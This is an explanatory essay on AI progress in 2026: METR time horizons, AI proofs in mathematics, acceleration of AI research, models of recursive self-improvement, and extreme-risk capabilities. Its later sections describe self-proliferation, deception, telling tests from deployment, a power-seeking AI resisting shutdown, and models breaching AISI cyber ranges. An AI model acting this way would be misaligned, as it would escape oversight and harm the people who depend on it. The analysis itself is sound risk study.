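*tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of forum posts, lists GPT-5's original 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which imply that *b* is about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. It would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute, although METR doesn't publish 99% figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The 50% figure is therefore of little use to a company that wants to use a model's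 work without checking it.

The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

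METR's human times also come from people new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in roughly two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less time. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for models released over three years. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

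| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

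GPT-5's figure rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 mainly because the mix of tasks changed. METR (2026) later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%.

Between 2019 and 2025, the best model's time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's revised estimate of the doubling time was 131 days using only models released since 2023, and 89 days using only those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, described the change as a rise from about threefold growth a year to tenfold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computation.

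That slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is nearly 700 times GPT-4's.

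The full title of METR's update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To time a week-long task properly, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a week each, and some of them would fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

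### Objections to the chart

Some critics think METR's figures are too high. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a small number of similar tasks determine an important part of the curve. Many of the tasks lasting a few hours came from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise a model's time horizon by training it on them without making it better at long work in general.

Others think the figures are too low, because METR requires the same success rate at every task length even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates from METR's own data that its human testers would succeed at only 22% of 16-hour tasks. It proposes measuring instead the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those testers. On that measure, GPT-5's horizon was 4.5 hours, about twice its original 50% horizon, and model horizons doubled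 every 1.9 months. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Better-paid testers might have succeeded much more often.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exact, even when it is based on one or two attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short and the trend could change, but this possible bias remains untested.

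Even an error in the level as large as a factor of 2.3 would shift forecasts by only a little over four months, given a doubling time of 3.6 months. A more serious possibility is that the chart measures the wrong kind of work.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of rapid progress on work that a program or a specialist can check. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although some people suspected that nobody had tried hard to solve them or that similar solutions already existed.

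That explanation can't account for what followed. In the autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. It concerns these equations for a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its velocity can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official problem statement accepts an example of blowup under a smooth outside force as an answer, and the AI proof constructed one.

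An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for *s* greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the hypothesis is true, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is about as accurate as it could be.

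Patel says these systems' main strengths are persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A system can spend days trying an approach, finding the flaw, and starting again. It also draws on far more of the literature than any mathematician has read. A model can write its proof in a formal language for Lean, a proof checker that rejects any step that doesn't follow. People then have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they don't have to search the proof for subtle gaps.

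These results show that language models can carry out a long chain of reasoning, since a single wrong step would have invalidated either proof.

### Proof and the rest of mathematics

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but argues that mathematics is more than proof. In an essay that Patel quotes, he sees "very little evidence that [AI systems] can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Group theory, for example, mattered because it gave mathematicians a new way to describe symmetry and let them ask questions that nobody could have stated before.

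The 2026 results are consistent with this. People had posed both famous problems long before. Patel agrees that AI has progressed most where answers are easiest to verify, such as in finding counterexamples. The Navier–Stokes proof is in effect a counterexample to the idea that smooth flows stay smooth, and an earlier OpenAI result disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* dots can be exactly one unit apart. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to fit into that pattern, since a proof has to rule out every exception.

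Patel replies to Ord that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without needing those other abilities. It is hard to dispute that AI can be useful without them, since many valuable problems are already well defined, and Patel thinks AI research has unusually many. But his reply doesn't help to show that AI can do the rest of a mathematician's job.

Ord's evidence is also weaker than it seems, because nobody can recognise a profound new field in its first few months. If a model had proposed one in October 2026, mathematicians might need years to recognise its importance. The same delay makes it hard to train models to propose such fields, because a developer can reward a correct proof the same day but can't wait twenty years to find out whether a question was good.

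### Work without an answer key

Most jobs depend more on judgment than on solving problems with checkable answers. A manager has to decide what is worth doing, and an editor has to judge when an article is good enough. If progress on checkable tasks carried over to such work, the trend in time horizons would be a fair guide to when AI could do most jobs. Early evidence suggests that some of this progress carries over, but much less than the trend implies.

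METR has long warned about this. Its earlier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. In a small 2025 METR study, code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code METR reviewed was ready for the project to accept, because it lacked, for example, proper documentation or enough tests. That model is now old, but the study shows how work can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable to an employer.

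The November update tested judgment more directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of test and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said much more work was needed to understand this fully.

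Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by testing models on its own employees' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its combined index of benchmark scores. The tasks are a narrow sample because they come from one research group, but they are work that people were paid to do.

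OpenAI's internal figures are more mixed. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Two months later, the company published success rates, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

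The 46% figure is close to what METR's tests would predict for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours on the revised task set. So OpenAI's agents in late 2026 did about as well on real research as GPT-5, from August 2025, did on METR's tidier tasks. By this rough comparison, performance on real work lags performance on the tests by a little over a year.

The lag looks longer for reliable work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with projections of METR's trend. The projected 80% time horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Both are shorter than the 25 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 a year earlier.

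Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. When Naam matched the projections to the models the companies used, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Staff may also give agents some tasks that nobody could do, or harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rose. The data leave out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures and may be ahead.

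Even with a gap that large, time horizons on real work could soon reach today's test levels. If horizons on real work are *k* times shorter than on tests but both double every *d* months, real work lags by *d* × log₂(*k*) months. With *d* = 3.6, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 18 months and a 133-fold gap about 25 months. An optimist could accept all of Naam's figures and still expect agents to finish week-long projects reliably before 2030.

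So the growth rate on real work matters more than the present gap, but there is little evidence about it. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, but there too it mostly used benchmarks with definite scores. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the formula will underestimate the delay. But four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, particularly if the mix of tasks changed.

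Developers could speed up progress on open-ended work if they had a good way to score it. They can have one model grade another's essay or research plan and use the grades for reinforcement learning. But a model trained this way learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong. METR's philosophy test is informative because it involves scoring arguments, which is the same kind of task. If models come to grade such work as well as experts do, developers could use them much as they now use proof checkers in mathematics.

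## Whether AI can do the research that would fill the gaps

Current techniques could lead to general intelligence without reaching it themselves, if they can produce an AI system good enough at research to find what is missing. That might be LeCun's world model, a way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, or something nobody has thought of yet. Someone can therefore accept nearly every criticism of language models and still expect AGI soon.

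The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Salvaggio quotes as arguing in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Today's version requires only that the machine be good at AI research. An explosion may not be necessary either. If ideas as big as the transformer normally arrive about every seven years, doubling the speed of research would bring the next one in three and a half.

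### Whether a model could invent its successor

The opposite claim is that language models can refine current methods but can't invent the architecture that would replace them. Salvaggio makes a version of this argument. He doesn't think models' gains in code and mathematics carry over to the other things a self-improving system would have to do, such as choosing its own tasks.

His best evidence is a study from summer 2026. The researchers took questions from not-yet-published papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had to design experiments to answer each question, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They didn't use feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

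An agent that can't tell when to start over is unlikely to invent a new architecture. Yet AI systems readily abandon failed proofs, presumably because a flaw in a proof is easier to identify than a bad research plan. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, so it describes models that are already out of date.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what might make self-improvement stall. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said research gets stuck wherever the models are weakest, for example in judgment or in checking their own work. So a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said whether it stalls depends on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the two are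 close, even a million automated researchers would soon run out of things to find. The comparison with children suggests they are not close, at least in how they use data.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Early in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He now expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

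Ord complained that in mathematics, AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions. Patel thinks this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling a long list of minor conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. AI developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and deep learning has got this far without much new theory. A system that tried thousands of small ideas would be far more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

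Patel's example is the transformer. Before 2017, many researchers had seen that attention, a way for a network to pass information between distant parts of a text, could help with long sequences and let training run in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the biggest idea in the field came from combining nearby ideas, which current models excel at.

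That is a good answer to the claim that models can't invent a new architecture, but it benefits from hindsight. In 2015 attention was one promising idea among many, and researchers had to find out which would keep working at scale. The cost of such tests is the main weakness in the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a proof cheaply, while a frontier training run costs around $500 million, so testing a hundred new architectures at full size would cost about $50 billion. Researchers test ideas on small models instead, but the results don't always hold for large ones.

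*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* includes Patel's reply to a reader who uses AI at work every day and wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything. But he argued that progress in one narrow field, AI research, would produce models that are better in general, and could fit as much progress into a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

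Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that before a system can improve a metric, somebody has to define one that the system can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good metrics exist. Developers already measure pretraining by a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. They could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on writing from before 1700. He added that real breakthroughs improve many metrics at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it is also good at generating text and images.

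Wu's objection still holds. An automated researcher trying to minimise loss in 2023 would have had little reason to invent reasoning models, since next-token loss is a poor guide to reasoning. Models now score close to 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but still don't learn a job over several months as a person does, so a developer could reach the video-game target without producing the ability it was meant to measure. Using many metrics makes this less likely, but somebody still has to notice which abilities they all miss.

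On data, Patel replied that the gains have come mainly from better ways to filter text and create synthetic text, which take no expertise outside AI research. This is convincing for pretraining but less so for jobs whose skills nobody has written down, where developers may still have to record people at work or pay experts to judge the results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted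 free use of Anthropic's models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and since October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
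| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the third row comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Most, but not all, of the team accepted the overall judgment of about twofold.

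METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its subjective estimate of about 80% for AI's share applies to October 2026, and it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

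According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had an interest in the result because, according to Salvaggio, it was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But the company had been more cautious in public than its data required. Brinsa reports that in August it said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report.

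The acceleration is also hard for outsiders to see because it depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Why researchers must be speeding up by more than that

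In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how this could be consistent with a twofold speed-up. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from both more training computation and better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. With Genewein and colleagues' figures, in which computation grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times.

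Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that research output is proportional to

√(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation for experiments doesn't change, two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas. Both the polls and the formula are rough, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

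Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computation and organisational investment.

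In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The laboratory may have sped up in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been exaggerating. But both statements could also be true. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) raises the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. In that case, AI's help would be essential and a steady trend would be unsurprising.

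OpenAI's September figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. Patel reports that the tenth who use it most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Both increases are large, but neither shows that the company's models are improving faster. A researcher who spends seven times as much on agents could be running seven times as many useful experiments or just many more mediocre ones.

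### A simple model of the feedback loop

Even a real doubling of the pace could be a single step up or the start of something much faster. Which one it is depends on two rates. Suppose that each time a developer doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, the next doubling takes *k* times as much research effort, because people find the easy ideas first. Suppose also that each doubling lets AI raise the research effort available per month by a factor of *m*. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the *n*th takes

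T = 12 × (k/m)^(n − 1) months

The table shows the result when *k* is 2. The numbers are invented.

| Effort after each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1.5 | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 38 |
| m = 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| m = 2.5 | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Labour × 2.5, fixed computation for experiments | 12 months | 15 | 19 | 31 |

When *m* is greater than *k*, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With *m* at 2.5, the doubling times add up to only 60 months, so the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in five years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to bend such a curve into an S shape, but nobody knows where it would bend.

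The last row uses Cotra's square-root formula. AI multiplies the labour by 2.5 with each doubling, but research effort grows only about 1.6-fold. This is less than *k*, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. More efficient algorithms would lessen the slowdown by reducing the compute that experiments need, except for ideas that researchers can test only in very large runs. The slowdown would be worse if experiments and labour are even harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

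*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be valuable evidence about the last row of the table, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Estimates of how strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues build a fuller version of this model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human labour or computation. This requires a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. For this to happen, they calculate, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based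 on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it has been rising.

Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In September he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he cites, imply only about 1.7 times. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he sees sharply diminishing returns and no runaway acceleration. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

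METR's report, which appeared six weeks later, weakens Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but not his main argument. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout, so its pace of progress could have doubled even if the loop was too weak to sustain itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a study of self-improving systems, makes the more general point that gains over a few generations of models need not continue to compound.

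Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the odds close to even. In older models of research, enough weak researchers equal one strong one, which would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computation. If only the amount of work improves, progress is limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving only the share of tasks forces the developer to divide the same computation among more of them.

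A self-sustaining acceleration needs both kinds of progress to have a return above 1, meaning that the gains from research outweigh the extra effort the next round requires. Using past data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 on the share of tasks and 1.07 on efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An acceleration took off in 49% of simulations. In the simple model above, with *k* at 2, a return of 1.07 would make *m* about 2.1, and each doubling would take only 5% less time than the one before. So even if the loop sustains itself, the explosion might start slowly.

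The 49% reflects uncertainty in the data more than the likelihood of a takeoff. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains took off, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did, and published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also leaves out limits on computation for experiments, and including them would probably lower the odds.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

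Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped refit the Chinchilla formula, and Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, discussed with Patel (2026) the odds that AI will greatly speed up progress, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better AI would use a fixed stock of computation and roughly fixed data efficiently enough to make years of progress in months. He thinks the evidence is too thin to support more confidence.

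Kokotajlo thinks developers are close to automating the whole research process, and he puts the chance that they manage it in 2027 slightly above 50%. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a great deal, and weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly".

Kokotajlo's view therefore depends on automated researchers solving the problem that Sutskever and Sutton consider fundamental. He could be right, since millions of fast researchers might find in a year what would take people decades. But if a better way to learn can be tested only through long experience or in very large training runs, more researchers would help much less. The published evidence seems to support Erdil's caution better, though Anthropic's redacted evidence could change that.

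Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than these numbers suggest, because both think even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. Their forecasts for 2027 should help show who is closer to the truth. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.

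## Which capabilities extreme risk would require

Erdil and Kokotajlo argued about when AI will be able to do nearly everything. But a disaster might require only the abilities for one particular kind of harm, and people could supply some of those themselves.

### Nine dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines extreme risks by their scale. Its examples are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also counts severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or people and governments losing power on a wide scale. These thresholds are far below human extinction, so someone who finds extinction by AI absurd could still take extreme risk seriously.

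The group, which included Kokotajlo and Yoshua Bengio, listed nine capabilities that could contribute to such harm.

| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems while avoiding detection |
| Deception | Keep up believable lies, or pass as a person |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shape people's beliefs, and get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
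| Political strategy | Plan how to gain influence where many actors are competing |
| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or make existing ones more dangerous |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
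| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money and pay for computers to run other AI systems |

In Shevlane and colleagues' list of capabilities, only weapons acquisition clearly involves handling physical objects, and the example given is a model that assembles a biological weapon with human help. The list doesn't include continual learning. Long-horizon planning comes closest to what critics think language models lack, because the list describes it as planning that works in new settings without much trial and error.

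The most dangerous cases would probably combine several capabilities, because causing extreme harm is hard. Even well-funded terrorist groups that try often fail. But a model doesn't need every ability itself, since its user, hired workers or other AI systems can provide what it lacks.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has harmful aims of its own. Developers would separately test whether the model is inclined to do harm. This rule is cautious but sensible, because someone who steals a model can choose what to use it for, however well it behaved for its developer.

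### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that a system that tried to take power from people would need a more specific combination: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, was interested in this combination because power helps with almost any goal. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but a system that understood the value of power might also try to stop people from repairing the damage.

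The three conditions call for quite different world models:

- **Advanced capability** means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. The system needs a good model only of the field in question. A hacking system has to predict how software will respond, but it doesn't need to know what happens to a full glass on a tilted tray.
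- **Agentic planning** means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of goals, by using a model of what actions lead to. That model can be tiny. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, qualifies although its model covers nothing beyond the board.
- **Strategic awareness** means that the model used for planning also covers people, institutions and the system's own position. The system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown.

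Strategic awareness needs by far the broadest model of the world, but much of that model concerns things people write about, such as how companies supervise their computers and why they might switch one off. A language model could therefore gain strategic awareness before it could reliably do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. To be strategically aware, though, a system must also use this knowledge when it chooses what to do.

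Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume AGI or a system that can keep learning after training. He grants that some systems meeting his conditions wouldn't be very threatening, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. In 2021 he estimated a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible and affordable by 2070, and roughly a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then, which implies a risk of about 8% if they do become feasible and affordable. A year later he raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

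He also saw reasons why companies might not build such systems. Translating text and classifying proteins, for example, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness. This point was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because the leading developers now compete to sell agents that plan.

### Cyberattacks

A criminal who wants to attack computer networks needs a model that is good at cyber-offence and can plan over many steps. The model doesn't need physical skills. It doesn't need general intelligence either, because the criminal can choose the targets and decide what to do with the access.

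The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy had stronger protections than the earlier range and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results AISI published on 1 December.

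| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be high. The models received only a goal and had to work out how to reach it, which involved original security research of a kind AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

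*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the range differs from real organisations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI was responding to alarms. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, one standard protection was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

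The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these differences. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert security team time to notice it. But others may have made the range harder than a real network, since real organisations have careless users and forgotten old machines. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

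Tests on real products suggest that the models still have a lot to learn. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for finding previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, which suggests that human labels are a rough guide to what is difficult for a model.

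None of these tests measured extreme harm. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy. Even if all succeeded, they would have to average about $34 million in damage to reach a total of $200 billion, and defenders would presumably react long before the last one. Model usage is cheap enough for a very large campaign, but whether one could do that much damage depends on how similar the targets are, how quickly they recover and how much AI helps their defenders. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

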